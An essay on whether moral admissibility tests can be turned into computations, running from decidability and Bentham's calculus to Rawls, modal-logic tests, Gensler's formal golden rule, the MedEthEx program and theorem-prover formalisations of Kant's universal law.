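# Turning "ought" into a computation: moral admissibility tests as decision procedures, and their limits

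## What does it mean to turn an "ought" into a computation?

Many ethical theories include a test for what a person may do. Immanuel Kant asked whether everyone could act on the person's principle. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon asked instead whether anyone could reasonably reject it. Both are *admissibility tests*, conditions that an action, plan or principle must meet to be morally allowed. Philosophers mostly apply these tests by reflection and then argue about the results. It is a separate question whether anyone could apply them mechanically, by following written instructions or running a program, and still get the right answers.

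Turning an "ought" into a computation takes three steps. First, someone describes the case in a fixed format that lists the parties, the open options, and what each option does to each party. Second, someone supplies the *background premises*, the factual and causal statements that a formal test needs to return a verdict. Third, the computation applies a rule to the description and the premises.

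### Three plans for one street

Suppose a town council has to resurface a street at night. Three households live close enough to hear the drills, and the engineers have drawn up three schedules. The council measures each household's burden in nights of broken sleep and adopts the rule that a schedule is admissible if its largest burden on any household is no greater than the largest burden under any other schedule.

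| Plan | First household | Second household | Third household | Largest burden | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | admissible |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 | not admissible |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | not admissible |

Only A passes. Finding the largest number takes two comparisons in each of the three rows, and finding the smallest of those three results takes two more. The whole test therefore takes eight comparisons, all simple enough for a child to make.

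People supplied everything else in the table. The engineers estimated the nights from assumptions about how far the noise carries and how long the crew needs at each end of the street. The council decided that a broken night counts the same in every house. If the first household has a newborn and the council counts its nights double, the largest burdens become 6, 5 and 8, and B passes instead of A. The result also depends on which households the council includes, since B passes if it forgets the second one.

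The result also depends on the rule the council chose. If it had chosen to minimise total broken nights, A and B would have tied at six and both would have passed. If it had chosen to disturb as few households as possible, only A would have failed, because A wakes all three households and the other plans each wake two. The arithmetic is equally easy under each rule and gives no reason to prefer one.

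### Decidable, undecidable, undetermined

Logicians have exact terms for what can and cannot happen in the third step. A *decision procedure* is a finite set of instructions that gives a correct yes or no for every case in its range, without requiring judgement. For example, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. Anyone who can divide can use this rule to find that 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not.

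A class of questions is *decidable* if a decision procedure for it exists. For example, whether a guest list contains the same name twice is decidable, because we can compare each name with all the names below it, and the list is finite. A class can be decidable even if the only known procedure would take too long to be practical.

A class is *semi-decidable* if some procedure confirms every "yes" but may run for ever when the answer is "no". For example, if a program on a frozen computer eventually finishes, someone who waits will find out. But if it is still running after an hour, it may finish in the next minute or never, and more waiting can't confirm that it never will. If a second procedure confirmed every "no", the class would be decidable, because someone could alternate between the two procedures until one answered. Mathematicians have known since Alan Turing's work of 1936 that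 no procedure confirms every "no" for the question of whether a program will finish.

That makes the question of finishing *undecidable* as well, meaning that no decision procedure for it can exist. A firm that rewrites its payroll software faces another undecidable question if it wants to know whether the new version will behave exactly like the old one on every possible input. Testers can compare the two on thousands of inputs, and a programmer can prove that many pairs of programs agree, but no single procedure gives the right answer for every pair.

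"Undecidable" describes a class of questions, not a single question. If a single yes-or-no question has a definite answer, then one of the two recipes "say yes" and "say no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. A finite set of such questions also has a correct recipe, which is to look up each answer in a list. So only a class with infinitely many cases can be undecidable. Some infinite classes are still decidable. For example, there are infinitely many possible tables of plans and whole-number burdens, and the council's rule settles each of them.

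A procedure can also fail to settle a single case because information is missing. Suppose a damaged parish register gives a year of birth as 19_6, with the third digit smudged. We cannot tell whether it was a leap year, because 1916 was and 1906 was not. The answer is *undetermined*, meaning that the available information does not fix the verdict. The leap-year rule still works, and a faster computer would not help, but a better copy of the register would. Missing information does not always matter, since 19_7 is not a leap year whatever the third digit was.

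### From Leibniz to Bentham

The ambition to settle moral questions by calculation is far older than this vocabulary. The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, in *The True Method*, a short French text probably of 1677, wondered why mathematicians avoid the errors that trouble everyone else. He concluded that they can check a result without going through the reasoning behind it, because they run the check on symbols rather than on things. To test whether 1,677 times 365 is 612,105, nobody lays out 365 piles of stones. It is enough to cast out nines: add up the digits of each number until one digit remains, which gives 3, 5 and 6, then multiply 3 by 5 and do the same to the 15. The result is 6 again, as it should be. (The check catches many slips but not all. It misses two digits that have changed places.)

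Leibniz wanted symbols of this sort for every human thought. He listed morality, politics and law among the fields in which able people had offered proofs without any simple way to check them. Once the symbols existed, he would answer a doubter with "Let us calculate, sir" and settle the question with pen and ink. He added that the calculation could yield only what reasoning can draw from the information given, which had to come first from experience. When the facts were insufficient, he expected to calculate what was most probable.

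Leibniz never completed the language. According to the article *Leibniz* in the *Dictionary of Scientific Biography*, his mechanical procedure for making decisions went no further than a few attempts at an "alphabet" of concepts, which he never managed to prove complete. Of the three steps, he was stuck on the fixed format.

Francis Hutcheson used algebra rather than a universal language. In *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (first published in 1725), he sought a "universal Canon to compute the Morality of any Actions". Its first axiom is M = B × A, where M is the amount of public good a person produces, B is their benevolence and A is their ability. Hutcheson equates virtue with benevolence, so virtue is B = M/A. Suppose a rich man and a poor man each do 10 units of good, but the rich man could have done 100 and the poor man only 10. The rich man's virtue is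 0.1 and the poor man's is 1, which is the maximum because nobody can do more good than they are able to do. Hutcheson also corrects for the agent's self-interest, I. He subtracts it from M when the good deed also served that interest (B = (M − I)/A) and adds it when the deed went against that interest (B = (M + I)/A).

The algebra is elementary, but the letters stand for quantities that nobody knew how to measure. Hutcheson seems to have come to a similar view. He left the formulas out of the fourth edition of the *Inquiry* (1738), explaining in the preface that they had "appear'd useless, and were disagreeable to some Readers", but he kept the principle that the best action is the one that produces "the greatest Happiness for the greatest Numbers".

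The English jurist Jeremy Bentham (1789), in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, gave something much closer to a list of instructions. He tells the reader to start with one person whom the act affects, value each pleasure and pain it produces at first, then each it produces afterwards, and take the balance. The reader repeats this for every other person concerned, adds up the results separately for those who come out ahead and those who come out behind, and takes the balance of the two totals.

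In Bentham's chapter, the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it comes. Judging a whole act also requires its "fecundity" (the chance that more sensations of the same kind will follow), its "purity" (the chance that sensations of the opposite kind will not follow) and its "extent" (the number of people affected). But the chapter gives no unit of intensity and no rate for trading off an hour of mild pleasure against a minute of strong pleasure, so two people could follow it carefully and reach opposite conclusions about the same act.

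### What makes an act right, and how to find out

Bentham did not expect anyone to go through this whole process before every moral judgement. He thought people should keep the process in mind, and that their reasoning would be more exact the closer it came to the full procedure. That leaves unclear what the calculus is for, if people are not meant to decide by it.

The usual answer is that it states a *criterion of rightness*, meaning what makes an act right, whether or not anyone could use that criterion to decide what to do. R. Eugene Bales's *Act-utilitarianism* (1971) made the distinction between such a criterion and a decision procedure prominent. Act-utilitarianism holds that an act is right if and only if no alternative to it would do more good, and Bales was replying to critics who rejected the theory on the grounds that nobody could live by it.

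The paper's Polish version, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973), contains the objections in full. In one, a man is drowning, and a bystander who sits down to compare the benefits of helping and not helping has, in effect, chosen not to help. Another objection is a regress. An agent who can do A or B must calculate which is better. But calculating is itself a third option, C, so the agent must work out whether to take it. Working that out is a fourth option, and so on without end. Defenders of the theory usually reply that rules of thumb, such as "keep your promises", save the time needed to calculate. The critics answer that the agent must still work out whether to follow the rule in this particular case, which starts the regress again.

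Bales holds that such arguments fail because they confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. The regress starts only if the agent has a duty to apply the principle before acting. If the principle only determines which act is right, it imposes no such duty, and the bystander who jumps into the river without thinking has done the right thing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism (the family of theories that judge acts by their results) uses two comparisons to show that a criterion of right action need not be a procedure for making decisions. The laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but golfers do not compute forces before a shot. Total return is the criterion of a good investment, but buying an index fund may be the best way to choose one. The utilitarian criterion can even imply that people ought not to try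 to calculate utility, if those who try usually miscalculate and do harm.

Some philosophers complain that a criterion loses its force if nobody consults it. The standard reply is that people can still use it to choose between decision procedures and to improve them. That is a fair reply for human agents, who can act on habit and intuition without consulting the criterion. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants a verdict from a machine, because a machine needs a procedure and the criterion alone does not supply one.

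Proving that no program can apply a moral test would not refute the test as a criterion, because an act might be right even if no method could establish that it is. A program that always returns an answer can also return the wrong one. A decision procedure has to be *correct*, which requires a standard for its answers. Pope Gregory XIII's calendar reform of 1582 set the standard for leap years, and the council's rule set it for the three road plans. Someone who rejects the council's rule has no reason to accept the procedure's verdict on the plans.

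### Rawls's competent judges

John Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, asked whether there is a reasonable procedure strong enough, "at least in some cases", to settle which of several competing interests should come first. He did not have a mechanical procedure in mind. He thought the objectivity of morals depended on whether such a reasonable procedure exists. Science is objective because people can test its claims by a reliable method, and he hoped to describe a method of the same standing for moral rules.

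Rawls's method begins with a class of "competent moral judges", people who have at least normal intelligence, know the facts of the case, reason with an open mind and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. He keeps only their "considered judgments". For a judgment to qualify, the judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the outcome, must have looked into the facts of a real conflict and must feel certain. Other competent judges must also have decided similar cases in the same way. If a third of them say one thing, a third say the opposite and the rest do not know, none of those judgments counts.

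The next task is to find principles that reproduce the surviving judgements. Rawls calls a set of principles an "explication" if any competent person who applied them intelligently and consistently would reach the same judgements, case by case. To be justified, the principles must also be able to win competent judges' free agreement after discussion and to resolve cases that people now find hard. When a principle conflicts with some of the considered judgements, the judges should also come to feel on reflection that the judgements, rather than the principle, were mistaken.

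This is not a decision procedure in the logician's sense, as Rawls admits. He concedes that his tests for a competent judge are vague, so in some cases nobody could say whether a person qualifies. He also writes that there are "no mechanical methods of discovery" for principles, and that finding good ones takes ingenuity. Better software would not remove the need for people, because Rawls requires the judges to reach their verdicts without consciously applying ethical principles. Otherwise the verdicts could not serve as independent evidence for the principles. A program that simply applied the principles would therefore be useless as a judge at that stage.

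Parts of the result look computable. Rawls ends with seven trial principles of justice, and the last reads almost like code: satisfy claims in order of strength, treat equal claims equally, and have people with equal claims to an indivisible good draw cards for it. Under the sixth principle, the strength of a claim depends on the need or want that the good can satisfy, so claims to food rank by hunger and not by the number of letters in a surname. Rawls adds that someone should devise a test of the need for food, but he leaves that to others.

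## How is a moral principle rewritten as a checkable condition?

Rawls left it to others to devise a test of hunger, and most moral principles need similar work before anyone can check a case against them. Someone has to replace the vague parts of the principle with statements that are either true or false of the case. Attempts to do this have started from a principle that philosophers already defend, from the consistency of one person's commitments, or from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases.

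### From principle to test proposition

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, written for people who design AI systems, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) express moral principles in quantified modal logic, which adds operators such as "possibly" to the ordinary logic of "all" and "some". They describe an action as an *action plan*, an if–then statement that gives the agent's reasons and the action. C(a) ⇒ A(a) means that agent a regards the reasons C as justifying the action A. An action plan is close to what Kant called a *maxim*, the principle a person acts on.

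Their generalisation principle asks whether the agent's reasons would still apply if everyone who had those reasons acted on them. Moving from "I do this for that purpose" to "everyone with that purpose does this" is *universalisation*. A plan passes if and only if:

◇P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

The innermost part of the formula means that everyone adopts the plan, a's reasons still apply, and a takes the action. P means that it is physically possible for all three to hold together. The diamond, ◇, means that a can rationally believe that this is possible, in the sense that rationality does not require a to deny it.

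Suppose someone sees watches on open display in a shop and steals one. The thief has two reasons: C₁, the thief would like an item on display, and C₂, the thief can get away with stealing it. A₁ is the theft. Putting these into the formula gives what Kim and colleagues call a *test proposition*:

◇P( ∀x (C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ A₁(x)) ∧ C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A₁(a) )

In words, the thief can rationally believe that it would still be possible to get away with the theft if everyone with the same reasons stole too. Kim and colleagues hold that this is false, because shops would install security and C₂(a) would stop being true. They suggest collecting evidence by asking shop owners how they would react to widespread theft. The formula needs the terms about a's own reasons to get this result, because without them everyone could hold the thief's plan in a world of locked display cases and never get a chance to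 act on it.

The verdict also depends on how the reasons are worded. *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) describes an ambulance driver who turns on the siren to get through heavy traffic to a meeting with the boss. With the reason worded that narrowly, the plan passes, because the situation is so rare that the driver could still get away with it if every driver did the same. But if the driver would also use the siren to collect the children from day care, the real reason is that being on time is important. That plan fails, because the city would crack down if everyone acted on it. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general reasons that still describe the agent's thinking. Logic can show that one set of reasons is more general than another, but someone still has to find out whether the driver would use the siren to collect the children.

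The second principle concerns utility:

◇∀B ( E(B) → u(A) ≥ u(B) )

Here A is the planned action, B is any alternative, and u is the total expected utility for everyone affected. E means that B is available in the same circumstances and passes the other two tests. So the agent must be able to believe that no permitted alternative would do more good. Kim and colleagues apply this test to a driver who pulls into a busy road without waiting for a gap. In some countries, other drivers expect this and make room. Where they don't expect it, waiting produces more utility and the plan fails the test, so a survey of local opinion about driving helps determine whether the test proposition is true.

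The third principle protects other people's autonomy. Agent a's plan is consistent with agent b's plan, C′(b) ⇒ A′(b), if:

◇P( A(a) ∧ A′(b) ) ∨ ¬□P( C(a) ∧ C′(b) )

The box, □, means that rationality requires a to believe what follows it. The formula is true if a can rationally believe either that both actions could happen or that the two sets of reasons could never apply together. Suppose b plans to cross the street to a bus stop if no cars are coming, and a pulls b back from a car that b has not noticed. The two actions conflict, but b's plan applies only when no cars are coming and a's only when one is, so a has not violated b's autonomy. This test needs no survey, because the contradiction can be read from the symbols.

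Another example from Kim and colleagues is less convincing. A pedestrian dashes in front of a car while a second car follows close behind. They say that braking passes the autonomy test, because the driver can rationally believe that braking might not cause a crash, "even if this is improbable". They say that not braking fails, because the driver cannot rationally believe that the pedestrian would escape serious injury. But the pedestrian might jump clear, which is also improbable but physically possible. The formula contains no probabilities that would separate the two cases, so the difference comes from a human judgement about what a driver can rationally believe.

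A program could generate most of these test propositions by putting a plan's reasons and action into a template. Kim and colleagues consider this fairly straightforward, though less so for utility. They borrow the notation of modal logic without defining a deductive system, so a computer has no rules for proving or refuting the propositions. People still have to write the plan honestly, estimate utilities and decide what it is rational to believe. The principles also refer to each other. The utility test considers only alternatives that respect autonomy, while the autonomy test protects only plans that are themselves ethical, so a programmer would have to decide where to begin.

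A plan that satisfies all three principles may still be wrong. Kim and colleagues offer them as necessary conditions and do not claim that the list is complete.

### Does this derive an "ought" from an "is"?

Kim and colleagues chose this design to avoid deriving an "ought" from an "is". They adopt a modest version of the rule against this, which says that no valid argument leads from purely non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion. Their example of the mistake is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from Twitter users and soon repeated racist remarks. The fact that some people talk like this does not imply that anyone should.

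Someone could fill the gap by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values, whatever those values are. The argument would then be valid, but the new premise would need its own justification, which more facts about our behaviour could not provide.

The argument against the thief has a different structure:

1. An action plan is ethical only if its test proposition is true.
2. The test proposition for the theft is false.
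3. Therefore the theft is unethical.

Kim and colleagues take the first premise, which is normative, from moral philosophy. Observation is supposed to support only the second premise. If the survey of shop owners came out differently, the verdict on theft might change, but the principle would not. The design works on this point, because Kim and colleagues never treat what people do as a reason for doing it.

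But the second premise is only partly empirical. Shop owners can tell us how they would respond to a wave of thefts, but whether it would be irrational to believe otherwise depends on a standard for how people ought to form beliefs. Principle and observation are therefore less separate than Kim and colleagues suggest, although the extra "ought" concerns belief rather than conduct. They also do not defend their principles in detail. Someone who rejects the first premise can accept every fact in the survey and still deny the conclusion.

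### Checking a person against their own commitments

The American philosopher Harry Gensler built a system that needs no survey, because it compares what a person does, believes and wants. Gensler, in *Formal Ethics* (1996), modelled his approach on formal logic. His principles are "formal" in that they mention only logical notions and variables that stand for any person or action. The system adds four axioms to ordinary logic:

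- **Prescriptivity:** a judgement that you ought to do something entails the imperative to do it.
- **Universalisability:** whatever is right in one case is right in any similar case, regardless of who is involved.
- **Rationality:** be consistent in what you believe and will.
- **Ends-means:** if you have an end, take the means that it requires.

Gensler (2017), in *Introduction to Logic*, gives universalisability an exact form. With → for "if… then" and ∧ for "and", it reads:

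RA → ∃F ( FA ∧ ■∀X (FX → RX) )

RA means that act A is all right, and ■ means "in every actual or hypothetical case". F is a *universal property*, which we can describe without evaluative words, proper names or words such as "I" and "this". "Stealing a neighbour's new computer" can be a universal property, but "stealing Pat's computer" cannot, because it names a person. So if an act is all right, it has some universal property that makes every act with that property, actual or hypothetical, all right.

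The system's best-known theorem is a version of the golden rule: "Treat others only as you consent to being treated in the same situation." Gensler illustrates the proof with the example of stealing a bicycle from a woman called Detra.

1. You take Detra's bicycle, and in acting you accept the imperative "take it".
2. By prescriptivity, "you ought not to take it" entails "don't take it". It follows that "take it" entails that taking it is all right. Rationality requires you to accept what your commitments entail, so you must believe that taking it is all right.
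3. By universalisability, you must then believe that it would be all right for Detra to take your bicycle in exactly the same situation.
4. "It is all right" entails "it may be done", so you must consent to her taking your bicycle in that situation.

If you take the bicycle but object to the idea of losing your own in the same way, you are inconsistent. The theorem rules out only that combination, so you can become consistent either by leaving the bicycle alone or by sincerely dropping the objection.

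Writing the golden rule in symbols also separates two readings that are easy to confuse in English. Gensler imagines a father who wants to punish his two-year-old for putting fingers into electrical outlets. The father would not want the punishment if he were two, but the rule tests whether he is willing *now* for someone to punish him if he were in the child's place. He is willing, because the punishment might save his life. The "if" is outside the wish in the first reading and inside it in the second. Gensler thinks Kant confused the two when he objected that a criminal could use the golden rule against the judge.

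A computer can check every step of such a proof. Given an accurate list of someone's actions and attitudes, it could also flag a forbidden combination. But it cannot determine whether the person knows the facts or has accurately imagined the other person's situation. Gensler's example is Electra, who thinks electric shocks are pleasant. She shocks other people and is willing for them to shock her, so she passes the test. A Nazi who sincerely wants to be killed if he turns out to be Jewish also passes.

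Gensler accepts this, saying that consistency leads reliably to right action only when combined with knowledge, imagination and rational desires. He argues against reducing all of morality to the rule in *Ethics and the Golden Rule* (2013). A later article, *The golden rule of ethics*, compares this formal reading with a "material" one based on rational desire and finds the two compatible. Requiring rational desires would exclude Electra, but someone would then have to judge which desires are rational.

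Requiring beliefs to be consistent can cause problems. Suppose six people have equal chances in a lottery that exactly one of them will win. It seems reasonable to believe of each person that they will lose, but not that all six will lose. In the textbook's standard system, we can prove that anyone who holds the six separate beliefs must also accept that nobody will win. Gensler suggests a narrower test that compares beliefs only in pairs, though he is not sure the example requires it.

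The choice of logic can also commit a program to one side of a moral dispute. In Standard Deontic Logic, a common formal system for "ought", it is a theorem that anyone who ought to do both a and b ought to do a. Nair (2021) discusses a possible counterexample in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*. A man is invited to his former girlfriend's wedding. It would be best for him to accept and behave well, but if he accepts, he will in fact behave badly, although he could behave well. Some philosophers conclude that he ought to accept and behave well, but deny that he ought to accept. A program that uses Standard Deontic Logic rules out their view in every case.

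### Learning a rule from ethicists' verdicts

In the mid-2000s the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson tried to derive the principle from the cases. Their first program, Jeremy, written with the computer scientist Chris Armen, implemented a version of Bentham's calculus. Bentham's calculus had no units, so they stipulated them. The program scored pleasure from −2 to 2 and multiplied the score by 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 for likelihood. It could do the calculation, but the group came to share the common objection that maximising pleasure can permit killing one person to save five.

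The British philosopher W. D. Ross held that we have several *prima facie* duties, each of which a stronger duty can override, and he left conflicts between them to intuition. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) drew on Ross in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, which describes MedEthEx, a program that learns a rule for resolving such conflicts. They say their method follows Rawls in moving back and forth between cases and principles. Rawls had denied that principles could be discovered mechanically, but MedEthEx mechanised the search for a principle in a very small domain.

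The program handles a single dilemma. A competent adult has refused treatment, and a health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option receives three scores:

- **Nonmaleficence (avoiding harm):** from −2, if the option is likely to cause severe harm that the worker could have prevented, to +2, if it is likely to prevent severe harm.
- **Beneficence (doing good):** from −2, if the other option would probably have improved the patient's life significantly, to +2, if this one will.
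- **Respect for autonomy:** −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a decision that seems less than fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that seems fully autonomous.

These scores allow 18 possible cases, and the program learned from four. The table lists the scores in the order harm, good, autonomy.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic for an infection likely to kill him, on long-standing religious grounds | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | accept |
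| A drug that only eases the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about it | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he is convinced he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | try again |
| Simple surgery on a large facial growth, because he is depressed and resigned to being an outcast | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | try again |

The verdicts came from the work of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist. Swapping the two options in each case gave the program four wrong answers as well. The program then searched for conditions that covered all the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

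The result compares the options by subtracting the second one's score from the first one's on each duty. The first option is preferable if the differences satisfy any row of this table:

| Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| any | any | at least 3 |
| at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
| at least 1 | any | at least −2 |
| any | at least 3 | at least −2 |

In the chemotherapy case, trying again leads by 2 on harm and 2 on good and trails by 2 on autonomy, so it satisfies the third row. As Anderson and colleagues word the whole rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would involve any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. Under this rule, the health worker accepts the patient's decision in 11 of the 18 cases and tries again in the other 7.

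Anderson and colleagues thought that a simpler program, which gave each duty a fixed weight and added up the results, could not express the relations between duties. Two of their own cases show why. Let h, g and r be the weights on harm, good and autonomy. The verdict on the antibiotic requires 3r > 4h + 4g. The verdict on chemotherapy requires h + g > r, so 4h + 4g > 4r. Together these give 3r > 4r, which is impossible if r is positive.

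Once someone enters the scores, applying the rule takes a few subtractions and comparisons. Assigning the scores is harder. Someone must decide whether a refusal is fully autonomous, and for a patient with an untreated fatal infection, the difference between +1 and +2 determines whether they live. The rule is also unreliable outside the 18 cases. If two options have identical scores, the second row makes each preferable to the other. Anderson and colleagues expected to revise the rule as new cases exposed such errors.

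Hooker and Kim object that ethicists' intuitions may be no more reliable than anyone else's, and that the method gives no answer when ethicists disagree. Both objections seem right, and the original paper concedes that the system can learn only where experts agree. Hooker and Kim also imagine a company that sends an innocent manager to prison to benefit ten thousand shareholders. They argue that the score for violating her autonomy would have to be −10,001 to outweigh the benefits. This argument is weaker because it assumes that the program adds the scores. In the learned rule, a large enough lead on autonomy decides the choice, whatever the other scores are.

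Learning from verdicts also raises the is-ought question. A rule drawn from statements such as "the doctor should accept the refusal" does not derive an "ought" from an "is", because those statements are already normative. If the statements instead have the form "ethicists say that the doctor should accept", they are facts about ethicists, and the rule depends on the added premise that the ethicists are right.

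MedEthEx is now mainly of historical interest. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents its successor as a general analyser of ethical dilemmas that develops principles for any domain through a dialogue with ethicists. A 2018 journal article, also called *GenEth*, describes an "Ethical Turing Test" that compares the program's principles with ethicists' judgements. Ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. But the program learned from ethicists, so the test would not reveal a mistake that most ethicists share.

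### Why agreement is harder to convert

Some admissibility tests depend on what people could accept from each other. Under Scanlon's test, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as the basis of an informed and unforced agreement. The logical form is simple, since the same condition must hold for every person, but the word "reasonably" makes that condition hard to check.

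Scanlon's test resembles the town council's rule for resurfacing the street if complaints depend only on the burdens listed in a table. The second household can then reject plan B, under which it loses five nights of sleep, because nobody loses more than three under plan A. For Scanlon, fairness and responsibility can also matter, so the household's complaint might be weaker if it had insisted on night work in the first place. He provides no scale for comparing such reasons, and no list of alternative principles like the council's list of three plans.

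A survey would help less here than with the watch thief, because it could count the people who reject a principle but not show which of them reject it reasonably. A programmer could define "reasonable" by listing the permitted objections and giving each a strength. The computer would then only have to compare numbers, but the programmer would already have answered most of the moral question by choosing those numbers.

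In the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's discourse ethics, a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it as a participant in a practical discussion. They must be able to accept the foreseeable consequences for each person's interests if everyone followed the norm. The difficulty is that Habermas requires an actual discussion, because one person reasoning alone may misunderstand what matters to the others.

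A computer could record who spoke and how they voted. It would be much harder to check that people agreed because of the arguments, without pressure or deception. Present disagreement also does not show that people could not agree after a better discussion.

The council could finish its table before applying its rule, but in the discussion Habermas describes, people may change their minds about what their interests are while they argue. The computer may therefore have no finished table to use until the discussion is over.

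## Can a theorem prover run Kant's universal law test?

One person can apply Kant's best-known test, the Formula of Universal Law, without a discussion. It tells people to act only on a maxim that they can, at the same time, will to become a universal law. Kim and colleagues' generalisation principle descends from this formula, but they gave no rules for proving or refuting its test propositions. Two later attempts to formalise Kant's test do give such rules. Singh (2022) ran her version on a computer in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, and Olson (2026) wrote out the proofs by hand in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*.

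### Three readings of "contradiction"

Kant's standard example is a man who needs money and considers borrowing it by falsely promising to repay it. He has to imagine a world in which everyone who needs money does the same, then ask whether he can will that world and his own act together without contradiction. Kant thought he could not, because in that world people would laugh at the promise.

It is less clear what contradicts what. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, distinguishes three answers and finds support for each in Kant's texts.

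On the *logical* reading, universalising the maxim makes the act inconceivable. If everyone in need made false promises, the practice of promising would die out. The man would then be imagining a world where everyone in need makes false promises and no such promises exist.

This reading works well for *conventional* acts, such as promising, which are possible only because people follow the rules of a practice. It fails for *natural* acts, such as killing, which depend only on the laws of nature. Korsgaard considers a mother who kills children who cry at night more than average, to get enough sleep. Every mother could follow that policy. The result would be horrible but conceivable, because killing remains possible however common it becomes.

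Some defenders of the logical reading suggest that the mother's maxim may fail only the second of Kant's two tests. A maxim fails the first test through a *contradiction in conception*, when nobody can think of it as a universal law. It fails the second through a *contradiction in the will*, when people can think of it as a universal law but cannot will it. Korsgaard replies that Kant connects the second test with wide duties, such as helping others, which leave people some choice about how much to do, while the duty not to kill a child leaves no such choice.

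On the *teleological* reading, instincts and types of action have natural purposes that the universal law must not conflict with. Kant argues against suicide this way, saying that self-love functions to preserve life, so a law of nature under which it led people to end their lives would contradict itself. This reading covers natural acts. But a person who wants to die doesn't need a working instinct of self-preservation, and Korsgaard objects that nothing in the person's plan commits them to that instinct's purpose.

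Korsgaard defends the *practical* reading, which holds that universalising a wrong maxim defeats the agent's own purpose. The man wants money, but in the world he wills, a false promise would not get him any. She bases this on Kant's claim that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means, because to will something is to see oneself as its cause. The man therefore wills that false promises work, since he is relying on one, and also wills a world where they don't.

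The practical reading also deals with an old objection to the formula, that "help the poor" seems to undermine itself because if everyone helped the poor, there would be no poor people left to help. The purpose of helping is to relieve poverty, and a world without poverty achieves that purpose.

To show how the practical reading handles a natural act, Korsgaard imagines someone who is second in line for a job and considers murdering the first candidate. The murderer's aim of holding the job includes staying alive, but if everyone did this, anyone who wanted the job would kill the murderer. She argues more generally that wanting something includes wanting to be secure in having it, and that universal violence would destroy that security.

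She admits that this does not cover every killing. Someone who kills out of hatred or revenge may want only the victim's death, and the killing would achieve that even if everyone did the same. A program that followed the practical reading faithfully would have the same gap.

### Early proposals

Moshe Kroy published a partial formalisation of Kant in 1976 but did not turn it into a program. As Singh describes it, the central idea is that an act permissible for one person is permissible for everyone. Olson regards the result as closer to the golden rule than to Kant.

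In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, the philosopher Thomas Powers (2005) considered a machine that would check a maxim for consistency and then class the act as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. He warned that such a test might be vacuous, forbidding only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. Programmers could add "buttressing" rules, but he suspected that reasoning with them would be *non-monotonic*. In non-monotonic reasoning, unlike in ordinary logic, a new premise can cancel an earlier conclusion, as when we conclude that a bird can fly and then learn that it is a penguin.

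A year later, in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) matched three views of Kant's test to three kinds of logic. On the first view, which he called mere consistency, the machine deduces actions directly from facts. The second treats the test as commonsense practical reasoning and uses non-monotonic logic. The third treats it as a search for coherence and borrows from the logic of belief revision, which describes how to adjust existing beliefs to fit a new one.

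None of these proposals was a working program. In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen (2018) noted that Powers gave no details of a formalisation, and they still regarded the universal law formula as an open problem. Powers's aims were also modest. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011), a reprint of Powers's article, suggests that a machine might achieve only an imitation of ethical deliberation, and that many humans may do no better.

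### Singh's definitions

Singh used Isabelle, an interactive theorem prover. Users write definitions and claims in a formal language, and the software checks each step of a proof and can search for proofs itself. Other researchers had already implemented a *dyadic deontic logic* in Isabelle, and Singh added about 100 lines to it. In this logic of obligation, every "ought" refers to a context, so O{A|B} means that A is obligatory in context B.

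Her definitions refer to *worlds*, which are complete ways that things could be:

- **Maxim:** a triple M = (C, A, G), read as "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G".
- **Willing:** person s wills M if s does A at every world where C holds, or ∀w (C → A(s)).
- **Effectiveness:** M is effective for s if, at every world, the goal comes about exactly when s wills the maxim, or ∀w (will(M, s) ↔ G).
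- **Failure to universalise:** M is not universalisable for s if, at every world, M is ineffective for s whenever everyone wills it.

Singh then added the Formula of Universal Law as an axiom: if a well-formed maxim is not universalisable for a person, it is prohibited for that person. In the false-promise example, C is being short of cash, A is promising falsely to repay a loan, and G is getting easy money. If everyone willed this maxim, lenders would stop lending and a false promise would no longer bring in money. The maxim would be ineffective and therefore not universalisable, so the axiom would prohibit it.

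The axiom is limited to "well-formed" maxims because Singh found, while working with the software, that the system becomes inconsistent if the axiom applies to every triple. Her example of a badly formed maxim is "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", in which the circumstances already contain the act and the goal.

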